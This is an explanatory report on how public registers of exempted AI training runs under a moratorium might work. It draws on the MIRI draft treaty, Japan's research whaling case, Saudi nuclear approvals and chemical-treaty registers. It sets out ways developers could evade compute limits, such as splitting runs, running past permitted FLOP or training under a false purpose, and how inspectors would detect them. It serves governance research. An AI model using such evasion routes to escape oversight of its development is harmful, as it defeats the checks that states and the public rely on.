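# Public registers of exempted AI training runs: what to publish, what to withhold and how outsiders can check

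## What an exemption register is and where the idea stands

An exemption register would be a standing public list of the large AI training runs that states had allowed despite an agreement to halt them. A training run is a computing job that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The agreed halt is a moratorium, and an exemption is permission for one run, or one kind of run, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. A granting body would decide on exemptions and keep the list, with one entry for each. Similar registers exist in other fields. For example, the Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals has one for states that continue to use restricted substances. In AI, neither a moratorium nor a register existed by early December 2026. Several of the few draft agreements and proposals allow exceptions, but there is little provision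 for telling the public about them.

States would want exemptions because a halt based on the size of training runs catches useful work along with dangerous work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that their halt would forgo some beneficial AI capabilities. Exemptions recover part of that loss, but they make the halt harder to check, because a data centre training a permitted model looks much like one training a forbidden model from the outside. Other states and citizens can tell them apart only if someone publishes which runs have permission, or if they trust whoever holds the list.

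### Size as a legal line

Governments and researchers measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of elementary calculations its chips perform from start to finish. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, so a one followed by 24 zeros is 10^24. A FLOP total differs from a chip's speed, which is a rate per second, so a slow cluster working for a year can reach the same total as a fast one working for a week.

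Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for international agreements made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold for training computation, measured in FLOP, and regulate whatever exceeds it. More computation in training tends to bring more capability, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Computation also depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. But it is a rough measure, because researchers disagree over whether to count only the main training phase or also later adjustment of the finished model, and because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would therefore have states meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may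 need revising every couple of months. Each revision would change which training runs need an exemption.

An invented case makes the quantities easier to follow. Suppose a developer wants to train a medical model with 3×10^24 FLOP on 2,000 H100-equivalent chips. An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with a rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they reach half the rated speed:

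- 2,000 chips × 990×10^12 operations a second × 0.5 = 9.9×10^17 operations a second
- 9.9×10^17 × 86,400 seconds in a day = about 8.6×10^22 FLOP a day
- 3×10^24 ÷ 8.6×10^22 = about 35 days

The 50 per cent figure is an assumption, though a common one, and Scher and colleagues use it in their cost estimates. The run would last 44 days at 40 per cent and 25 days at 70 per cent.

The medical run is small by the standards of the largest developers. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. But the medical run is nearly as large as the training run of a capable general model from 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese general-purpose reasoning model, took about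 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. An observer therefore could not tell from the FLOP count alone whether the developer was training a medical model or a general one.

Whether the run needs an exemption depends on the threshold negotiators choose. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected include thresholds of 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge) and 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues). The medical run exceeds all three. It falls below the 10^25 that the campaign group PauseAI proposes, but PauseAI also considers a model's parameters and expected capabilities, so the run might still come under the rules.

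### Exceptions and secrecy in the MIRI drafts

MIRI's staff have written the closest thing to working rules. One draft treaty stands on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book of nearly the same name. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The draft's article on training sets these limits, shown here with the time that the medical developer's 2,000 chips would take to reach each one:

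| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time for 2,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | From the start |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start; the treaty's agency approves and may monitor | About 3 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless a carveout applies | About 12 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban, unless a carveout applies | About 28 hours |

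Post-training is further training of an existing model. The separate limit matters for the example because many developers of specialised models start from a general one. If the medical developer did so, the ban would apply at a limit ten times lower than the one for training from scratch.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before work begins, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse a run if that access is inadequate. It agrees on a set of small changes in advance, can ask for copies of the model during training and at the end, and can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, and states can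 appeal against excessive delay. A run could therefore go ahead lawfully without anyone having decided to approve it, and a public list compiled from decisions would miss it.

The draft treaty calls an exemption a "carveout". Its Executive Council can authorise one by a two-thirds majority for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in forms that the agency's Director-General deems safe. A carveout can either let a run exceed 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The medical run is three times over the limit, so it would need the first kind.

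Carveouts apply to activities, and the draft does not require a separate vote for each run. A single vote on medical technology could cover the invented run and fifty others without the council considering any of them separately. A register that recorded only votes would have one entry for all of them. To show how much exempted training is going on, a register would need an entry for every run.

Under the draft, the agency shares nothing about declared training runs unless it determines that a run violates the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge whether a violation occurred. Other governments would therefore never hear of a run that the agency had wrongly approved, and they could not see whether one state's companies were winning more approvals than another's. The article also leaves unclear whether this secrecy rule covers runs under a carveout, because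 the rule appears among the provisions for runs below 10^24 FLOP.

Some of this secrecy is justified. The agency would hold training code and copies of unfinished models, which rivals would want to steal, and few states would hand them over without a promise of confidentiality. But the draft clause protects the existence of a run as fully as its code, even though the fact that a medical model is being trained with the council's permission is much less sensitive than that code.

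Scher and colleagues published their longer proposal in November 2025 with the same main thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It centres on the United States and China, which would be the first members of the Executive Council, and lets other powerful states join later. If the two-thirds rule of the book's draft applied to a council of two, either government could block any exemption. The agreement also supports independent efforts by Washington and Beijing to check compliance, through which the two governments would probably learn a good deal about each other's runs. Scher and colleagues do not include a public list of permitted runs among the agreement's main components, which are the council, chip controls, research restrictions, and measures for nonproliferation and enforcement. They count the leaking of sensitive information through verification as one of the agreement's drawbacks.

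The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues keeps both thresholds and adds no provision on exemptions, referring readers to the longer paper for the treaty text. The agreement forbids anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, 16 chips would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, four years to reach 10^24 and twelve years to complete the medical run. A lawful developer would therefore have to use a site that inspectors already watch. The inspectors would then know about the run, but a newspaper or a neighbouring state without inspectors of its own would not.

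### Joint laboratories, research preserves and waiting periods

Other proposals handle exceptions in ways that would give a register more or less to record. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require audits of developers above a FLOP threshold, covering their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would carry out the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Large runs would be lawful as long as they passed, so a medical developer would need a good audit, not an exemption. The public would then need to know who passed and on what evidence, rather than who received special permission.

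Several of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review give the exception to an institution. Bilge would reserve development above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5×10^25. Miotti and Wasil would reserve everything above 10^24 for a multinational consortium. Under either plan, the medical developer could not apply for an exemption itself, and the joint body would have to take on the project. A register would then list only one organisation's runs, which would make it simpler to keep, but outsiders would still want to know which states' projects the organisation accepted.

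The most recent design restricts chips. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. States would stop the production of chips that can train new models and allow only chips for inference, which means running existing models. They would register the older chips and gradually retire them. Three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. In the English version, carried by Mint, they suggest that states could, with enough cooperation, set up internationally governed "scientific preserves" where training-capable chips would serve "declared, transparent research workloads".

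That phrase is the closest any of these proposals comes to a public register. But the article gives the preserves only one sentence, and leaves open who would admit projects and whether declarations would go to inspectors, governments or everyone. Because the exemption applies to a place, outsiders would at least know where exempted training was supposed to happen. The plan's approach to detection also makes declarations more important for smaller runs. Eichengreen and colleagues expect monitoring to work because a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to move significantly beyond today's frontier, but they accept that training a small model on a single computer might be impossible to detect. The medical run, with 2,000 chips for five weeks, lies between those extremes, and monitoring designed for frontier runs could well miss it if nobody declared it.

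Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He asks for legislation to slow development instead. Companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build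 their own successors without human involvement.

The waiting period has narrow exceptions for safety work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such an exception would cover using a finished model in research, whereas the MIRI carveouts cover training a new one. Research would be harder to classify than training runs, because inspectors can compare a run's size with a threshold, but someone has to judge whether an experiment makes models safer or only more capable, and much research does both.

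### What binds anyone today

None of these proposals is in force. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Existing law uses FLOP thresholds, such as 10^25 in the EU AI Act, to decide which developers owe disclosures and other duties, but it does not ban runs above a certain size. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the main American precedent, a 2023 executive order that required reporting above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 the White House obtained a voluntary accord on superintelligence from leading companies and agreed with China on an incident hotline, but neither creates a moratorium from which a developer could seek an exemption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed options for a pause in the United States alone.

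In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from employees of AI laboratories, who would have to carry out a slowdown. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

The restraints now in operation are ones that companies have placed on themselves. Anthropic moved the main training phase of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

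Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can confirm little of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and the company decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. The critic accepts that the delay happened because Anthropic reported a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, but outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for the dates themselves.

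## The abuses a register has to expose

Even after the granting body has approved and registered the medical run, the developer could abuse the permission. It could lie about the purpose and train a general model instead. It could also start honestly and later change the run, for instance by adding large amounts of computer code to the training data in the third week because early results looked promising. The register entry would then become wrong, although the developer had filed it truthfully.

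The run could also grow past its permitted size. If the 2,000 chips ran for 60 days instead of 35, they would perform about 5×10^24 FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B.

A developer could avoid the exemption procedure altogether by splitting a run. Four runs of 7.5×10^23 FLOP, at about nine days each, add up to the medical run, and none exceeds the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty requires a carveout. The draft's lower limit for post-training is a partial defence, because the second run would continue training the model that the first one produced. But the agency could apply that limit only if it knew which model the second run had started from, and a developer trying to evade the rules would declare four unrelated models.

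The granting body could be at fault too. Its officials might favour applicants from a powerful state, or companies with friends in government. They might approve a run and never announce it. They might also renew an exemption out of habit after the reason for the first one had gone. Most of these abuses would leave a trace somewhere, though not always in the register:

| Abuse | Fact that would reveal it | Who could notice |
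|---|---|---|
| False or drifting purpose | The stated purpose and the reasons for the run's size, compared with the finished model's abilities | Researcher, insider |
| Run larger than allowed | The permitted FLOP, compared with the number of chips and the actual dates | Rival state, insider |
| One run split into several | The developer, site, dates and starting model of each run | Competitor, researcher |
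| Favouritism | The names of applicants, with the reasons for grants and refusals | Refused competitor |
| Approval never announced | A run at a known site with no entry, or a total that exceeds the number of entries | Insider, rival state |
| Renewal without need | The end date and results of the earlier run, with the reasons for the next | Researcher, rival state |

These observers would not all speak up. A rival state may keep quiet about what it has found to protect its intelligence sources, and employees who know what the chips are doing risk their jobs if they talk. A competitor that was refused an exemption has a reason to complain, so others may discount its complaint. Researchers can judge whether a purpose justifies a run's size only if somebody publishes the reasoning.

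### Japan's research whaling

A research exemption from a moratorium has already come before a court. Under the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, governments set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission, which cut the commercial limit to zero from 1986. Article VIII of the convention lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The government must report each permit to the Commission at once. It must also submit proposed permits in advance, with the research objectives, the number of whales and the likely effect on the stock, so that the Commission's Scientific Committee can comment, though the committee cannot block a permit.

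Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales under its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, which ran from 1987 to 2005. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with yearly targets of 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10 per cent), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The minke target was about double the old one. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

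In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges declined to define science or to decide the case on what individual officials had wanted. They asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, and they expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain its reasons. They could apply this test because Japan had filed a research plan with the Commission that contained the calculations behind the targets. To measure changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant, for instance, Japan's scientists had worked out how many animals they needed each year. These are their figures for a starting share of 90 per cent:

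| Yearly rate of decline to detect | Whales a year, over 6 years | Whales a year, over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

Australia accepted the equation but disputed the assumptions Japan's scientists had put into it. For minke whales they had used the six-year period, which requires far more animals. For fin and humpback whales they had used twelve years, although Japan justified the programme largely by the study of competition among the three species. The plan gave detailed reasons for only one of the six measurements behind the minke target, yet the choices consistently led to a figure of about 850. Japan's own expert called the six-year period "arbitrary", and Japan's lawyers gave the Court one explanation for the period, then withdrew it and gave another. For fin and humpback whales, the scientists had calculated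 that one central measurement needed at least 131 animals of each species a year, but they set the target at 50. The judges found that the missing explanations supported Australia's contention that Japan had fixed the total first and chosen the assumptions to fit.

The catch figures raised further doubts. Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season, but its average was about 450 a year, and it took only 103 in 2012–13. In the first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, though the yearly permits still allowed 50 of each. Japan blamed the shortfall partly on sabotage by protesters and a fire on its main ship, and said that smaller catches could still give useful results over a longer period or with less accuracy. The judges replied that this made it harder to see why the programme had needed 850 minke whales a year. By then JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and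 Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales.

The record also showed that Japan had renewed the programme as JARPA II before the Scientific Committee completed its final review of JARPA. For that reason, 63 of the committee's participants refused to review the new plan. The new programme had no end date. The judges thought the timing supported Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

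On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and that Japan had broken the moratorium by granting them. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to grant no more for JARPA II. Later that year the Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) directed the Scientific Committee to revise its permit reviews to reflect the Court's criteria, such as the method for choosing sample sizes and the gap between planned and actual catches.

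The Court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit proposed permits for review. An exempting state can therefore file everything on time and still abuse the exemption, so a register entry needs to give the reasons for a run's size as well as the size. The developer of the medical run would have to explain why it needs 3×10^24 FLOP rather than a tenth of that. Outsiders would find this explanation harder to check than Japan's sample sizes, because scaling laws link computation to medical skill much less exactly than the agreed equation linked the number of whales to statistical accuracy.

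The compute a run actually uses matters as well. A developer that receives permission for 3×10^24 FLOP and reports using only 10^24 has about 23 days of permitted chip time left over, and other states would want to know how that time was used.

Training runs, however, are much shorter than whale research, which lasts for years. The case took almost four years from Australia's application to the judgment, long enough for forty runs the length of the medical one. Australia could sue only because both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. A public register would need a much faster procedure behind it to stop a run, although a late finding could still block the next exemption.

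### Nuclear permissions for Saudi Arabia

Japan filed its permits and plans, but the US Energy Department withheld a set of nuclear approvals from the public altogether. American companies need the Secretary of Energy's specific permission to share nuclear know-how, such as blueprints, training and advice, with many other countries. These permissions are called Part 810 authorisations, after the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 810, and do not cover nuclear material or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019) says that Congress does not review them. It adds that the department may give a copy to anyone who asks at its public reading room, unless the applicant submits information showing that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position.

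Between 2017 and early 2019 the Department of Energy granted seven authorisations for Saudi Arabia and made none of them public. Daily Sabah (2019) reported on a document in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, which processes applications for the department, said that each company had asked in writing for secrecy. The department's *Statement from DOE Press Secretary on Saudi Arabia* (2019) explains that the authorisations were withheld because the companies had "determined" that they contained proprietary business information. The regulation requires an applicant to demonstrate harm, but the statement does not make clear whether any official tested the companies' claims.

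The approvals became public through a leak to Erin Banco of the Daily Beast, whose article *U.S. Companies Granted Authorizations for Nuclear Work in Saudi* reported six of them, citing two people who knew about them. Energy Secretary Rick Perry then confirmed the approvals in public testimony. On 28 March 2019 the department said there were seven, out of 37 that Perry had issued for 16 countries, so the sources had apparently missed one.

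Senator Tim Kaine then spent more than two months asking for the dates, and got them only after the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee appealed to the department, according to *Saudi Nuclear Permissions Granted After Murder* (Taheran, 2019). The dates were the most damaging fact. *U.S. shared nuclear power info with Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi killed* (Lincoln Daily News) reported that the department granted one authorisation on 18 October 2018, 16 days after the killing of the Washington Post commentator Jamal Khashoggi, and another the following February. US authorities held the highest levels of the Saudi government responsible for the killing. The dates would have given a competitor little help, but the companies' requests had kept them hidden along with the technical details.

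Nobody outside government could check the approvals for favouritism either. Congress was already investigating possible conflicts of interest among Trump administration officials over Saudi nuclear cooperation (Taheran 2019, *Congress Seeks Light on U.S. Nuclear Transfers*). But two weeks after the department's statement, ExchangeMonitor's *House Staff Briefed on DOE Decision to Export Nuke Power Tech* (2019) still did not name the companies. Without names, outsiders could not compare the companies that had received permission with the people under investigation.

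Despite the outcry, a 2019 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment accepted that the department had acted within its authority in granting the permissions without congressional review. The Energy Secretary had to report to Congress every year, but only on such matters as the number of applications and grants and the time each review took. Under the U.S. Code's *Interagency review of applications*, the secretary must also describe individual authorisations to congressional committees every 90 days, with any objections from other agencies, but only for "covered" countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, these are only China and Russia. The yearly totals could therefore be accurate without showing that any of the permissions were for Saudi Arabia.

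Congress gained more from the affair than the public did. In April 2019 four senators from both parties introduced a bill to require regular disclosure of Part 810 authorisations. A year later, *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described how committees had sometimes learned of developments in the Saudi talks from outside the agencies and had held up nominations to get information. The report recommended regular briefings. By July 2021 State Department officials were contacting committee staff every quarter to arrange briefings, which took place every several months. These covered nuclear cooperation agreements, negotiations and new initiatives, but they were for congressional staff, and the public still had no list to consult.

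### Where inspectors are needed

A public list is best at exposing needless renewals, because the evidence is dates, results and stated reasons, and the whaling case shows that outsiders can assess these. It can also expose a run that is larger than its stated purpose justifies. It would not reveal that a developer had written a convincing case for a medical model and then trained a general one. Proving that would require access to the training data or to the model for testing, and developers will not give the public either.

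Detecting a run that exceeded its permitted size also takes inspectors, unless the excess is very large. If outsiders know only that 2,000 chips ran for 44 days, the run could have used the permitted 3×10^24 FLOP, at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, or about 5.3×10^24, at 70 per cent, which is 75 per cent more than permitted. Inspectors could find out which from the chips' records. Rival states would catch cruder cheating, such as a site that kept running for months after the declared end date.

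A list could expose a developer that splits one training run into four of similar size and files them at the same site in successive weeks. If the developer used four subsidiaries at four sites, the entries might look unrelated. The MIRI draft lets the agency request copies of models, so inspectors could compare the starting parameters of each run with the final parameters of earlier ones. This would show whether the four runs were stages in the training of a single model.

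Inspectors are less useful against favouritism, because a favoured developer may obey every condition of its permit. Outsiders need the names of both successful and refused applicants, and the reasons for each decision, so that they can compare similar applicants, as researchers have done with exclusions from American tariffs.

Unannounced approvals are the hardest abuse for a register to expose, because there is no entry to question. If the register gave the total number of approvals, including confidential ones, inspectors could compare it with the runs they found at monitored sites. Satellite images or power data might also reveal undeclared activity. But inspectors would help only if they could report to someone other than the officials who grant exemptions. Under the MIRI draft, a single agency approves runs and monitors them. The Energy Department had to involve the State, Defense and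 Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the Saudi approvals, but the public still learned of them from two anonymous sources.

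## How existing treaties publish their exemptions

Some environmental treaties have had public lists of exemptions for about twenty years. The Stockholm Convention, in force since May 2004, covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that travel long distances and build up in the bodies of animals and people. When its member states ban a chemical, they often exempt a few uses for which industry has no substitute yet, such as parts for older vehicles. A government that wants to allow one of those uses must add itself to a public register.

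### Registering under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention's member states settle the list of exempt uses at their Conference of the Parties, and a government can choose only from that list. To register an exemption, the government emails a form to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. According to the convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, the Secretariat checks that an authorised government body sent the form, that it is correctly formatted, that the exemption is still open and that the information is clear and complete. Nobody assesses at this stage whether the country needs the exemption. The Secretariat then publishes the entry on the treaty's website.

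Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention, reproduced in the Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, sets a low minimum for the public register, which must list the types of exemption, the countries that hold them and the expiry dates. In practice the tables also have columns for quantity, purpose, reason and remarks. Under Article 4, countries that rely on provisions open to every member do not appear on the register.

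An exemption normally expires five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect. A government can choose an earlier date, or withdraw at any time, as Nigeria did in 2012 when it gave up its exemption for treating head lice and scabies with the pesticide lindane. A government that wants more time must justify its request well before the last Conference that meets ahead of the expiry date:

| Time before the Conference | Step |
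|---|---|
| 12 months | The government sends a report on why it still needs the exemption |
| 11 months | The Secretariat sends the report to all members and observers and asks for other information |
| 6 months | Members and observers reply |
| 5 months | The Secretariat passes everything it has received to all members |
| 3 months | The Secretariat circulates its own review, which covers costs and alternatives |
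| At the Conference | Members decide whether to extend, for up to five years |

A government that wants to keep its exemption must request an extension, or the exemption lapses. The Secretariat also posts these requests online.

Once no country is registered for a type of exemption, Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention also bars new registrations for it. The Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists several that closed in this way, including the use of the industrial chemical PFOS in carpets and in paper packaging. Iran, Nigeria and Viet Nam had registered for carpets, and their registrations ran out in August 2015. Without this rule, a government could come back years later and claim an exemption that every other country had given up.

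Some exemptions can last longer than the five-year limit. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions*, countries may use UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, in some replacement parts until the product wears out or until 2044, whichever comes first.

### What a reader finds in the register

The table for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, is short enough to read whole. In the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*, it has six entries from three countries:

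| Country | Exempt use | Quantity | Reason given | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Space and defence | About 1 ton a year | Heat insulators for defence equipment have no substitute | February 2030 |
| South Africa | Replacement parts and repair | 58.31 grams a year, and three vehicle counts | Several companies' reasons, one of them given twice | 2041 or 2044 at the latest |
| Türkiye (four entries) | Aerospace; space and defence; medical imaging; replacement parts | "Not known as yet" | In use, with no suitable alternative | February 2030; 2041 or 2044 at the latest for parts |

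Japan's entry is the most useful. A reader learns what the chemical does, roughly how much Japan uses and why it has not switched to an alternative, even though the use is military. The entry does not identify the manufacturer or the equipment.

South Africa's entry lists 58.31 grams a year, but its quantity column also lists 35,000 vehicles with less than 10 grams each. Those could total as much as 350 kilograms, about 6,000 times the first figure. According to the remarks, the entry summarises applications from several companies. It does not link the companies' reasons to their quantities, so readers cannot tell which company needs how much, or why.

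Longer tables are no more informative. The table for PFOA, a chemical that repels water and grease, has 21 entries not listed as expired, and only Japan's two give a quantity. South Korea gave the same reason for all ten of its entries: it needed more time. It mentioned the phase-out of fire-fighting foam even in its entries for medical implants and car interiors. Argentina registered an exemption for medical devices although its health ministry did not know whether any contained PFOA. It also registered one for fire-fighting foam that it did not appear to import or use, in case some turned up in existing installations. All of the roughly seventy expired entries for PFOS have "Not provided" in the quantity column.

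Governments have occasionally published the number of companies involved without naming them. Argentina reported that five companies had applied for the car-interior exemption. In its old entry for chlordane, a termite poison, China reported that six enterprises were making about 500 tons a year. In its entry for mirex, another termite poison, it reported only three producers, and anyone in the trade could probably have named them.

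### What governments know and the register omits

Governments collect much more than this from their companies. In February 2026 South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment, in *Informing the Industry, Interested, and Affected Parties about the Specific Exemptions Available* (2026), gave companies 30 days to apply for exemptions covering UV-328 and two other groups of chemicals. Each company had to state:

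- what it uses the chemicals for, and whether it makes, imports, exports or sells them
- the name of the manufacturer and the countries of import and export
- which exemption it wants
- why it does not use a safer alternative, with evidence

The department reviews the answers and then registers on South Africa's behalf. If it summarises them as it did for Dechlorane Plus, the manufacturers' names and the evidence will not be published. Viet Nam's entry for another flame retardant, decaBDE, also omits details about individual enterprises. According to the Stockholm Convention register, the environment ministry approves the amount for each enterprise case by case, but the published figure is a rough national estimate of 30 tons a year.

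Publishing so little does limited harm for chemicals, because the main aim is to end the use everywhere and the expiry date is the main means of doing that. But a reader would have no published information for checking whether one company was getting favours, or whether South Africa's car makers really lacked an alternative. The information exists, so publishing more of it would not require any new reporting by companies.

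### Mercury exemptions under the Minamata Convention

The Minamata Convention on mercury has a similar but less detailed register. Its exemptions give countries more time to stop making or trading in products such as mercury thermometers, or to stop using mercury in certain factories. The table gives the country, the product or process, the expiry date and a link to the government's explanation, but has no columns for quantities or companies.

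The Minamata Convention's *Format for the registration of exemptions for the products and processes* requires governments to attach a statement of need for each category. For factories, they may add each plant's identity, capacity and expected annual mercury use, but only "as appropriate". The United States, for instance, has an exemption until 2030 for chlor-alkali production, which makes chlorine and caustic soda, but the table of exemptions does not name any plants.

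Countries could easily register broad exemptions under the Minamata Convention. Of its 152 members in August 2025, 13 had submitted exemptions for products, and four of those had claimed every product on the list. Ghana and India claimed them for manufacture and trade, and Botswana and Madagascar for imports. Renewal was harder, since under *Decision MC-6/6* a government seeking an extension should supply specified information for each product or process. In November 2025 the members considered the first extension requests, from Bangladesh, India and Thailand, and granted all three in *Decision MC-6/7* (2025). India's extension covers only four groups of products, though its first exemption had covered them all. The other product exemptions lapsed at the end of 2025, and no country can register a new one against the same phase-out dates.

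The members granted every request, which suggests that a vote by governments is a weak check. The expiry date was a stronger one, since ten of the 13 countries let their exemptions end and India had to say which products it still needed.

### Methyl bromide and the published assessment

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a stricter procedure for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that the members accept as critical. A government must nominate a specific use and a tonnage, normally for one year, and show that no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. It must also count its existing stocks before it asks for more.

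A committee of specialists then examines the nomination. The committee is part of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the treaty's members and publishes the committee's findings with the name and country of each specialist. The committee can question the government, and it can recommend all or part of the amount or say it needs more information to assess the case. The treaty's members make the final decision. In their decision for 2025, they wrote that "all parties should strive to respect the results" of the panel's work.

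Anyone can see how much methyl bromide a government requested and how much it was allowed. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) charts both amounts for every year since 2005. For 2008, governments requested 8,298 tonnes and the members allowed 6,990, about 16 per cent less. Requests fell from more than 140 nominations for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes, to one for 2025.

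That last one came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows young plants known as runners. Canada's recent record looks like this:

| Year of use | Canada requested (tonnes) | Members allowed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.261 | 5.017 |
| 2022 | 5.017 | 5.017 |
| 2023 | 5.017 | 4.650 |
| 2024 | 3.857 | 3.857 |
| 2025 | 2.850 | 2.850, less any stocks |

Canada reported that it had used all 4.650 tonnes for 2023. In May 2024 the committee published an interim recommendation to approve the full 2.850 tonnes requested for 2025, and the panel issued its final report that August. The Montreal Protocol's members approved the amount in *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also recorded Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026 and asked it to report back by 1 February. A reader can follow the whole case from request to use, even for such a small amount of gas.

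However, only governments that apply for exemptions must report their stocks. The committee estimates that unreported stocks from before 2015 could amount to about 1,000 tonnes, 350 times Canada's last exemption. It also does not know what happened to the stocks of some earlier applicants, and has suggested that every country with stocks should report them. Countries may also have been using old stocks in the same sectors, so the committee warns that falling requests do not prove farmers have switched to alternatives.

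Much of the remaining use of methyl bromide needs no nomination. Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which kill pests in goods such as timber before they cross borders, are exempt from the phase-out as a class (Government of Canada, 2024). Canada cancelled soil fumigation in 2025 but still permits methyl bromide in enclosed spaces such as warehouses, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). None of the four volumes of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's 2026 report deals with critical-use nominations, and the methyl bromide chapter of its *Progress Report* (2026) is largely about quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Specialists spent months reviewing a few tonnes for one nursery, but there is no comparable review of whether each cargo needs fumigating. The committee was also concerned in 2024 that some governments did not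 know they had to report exempt uses.

### What would carry over to AI

Several of these rules would work for training runs with little change. The register could be public by default, permissions could lapse unless the holder justified an extension, and exempt categories could close when nobody used them. Publishing the amount requested beside the amount granted, as is done under the Montreal Protocol, would help most when amounts are poorly explained, as in the whaling case.

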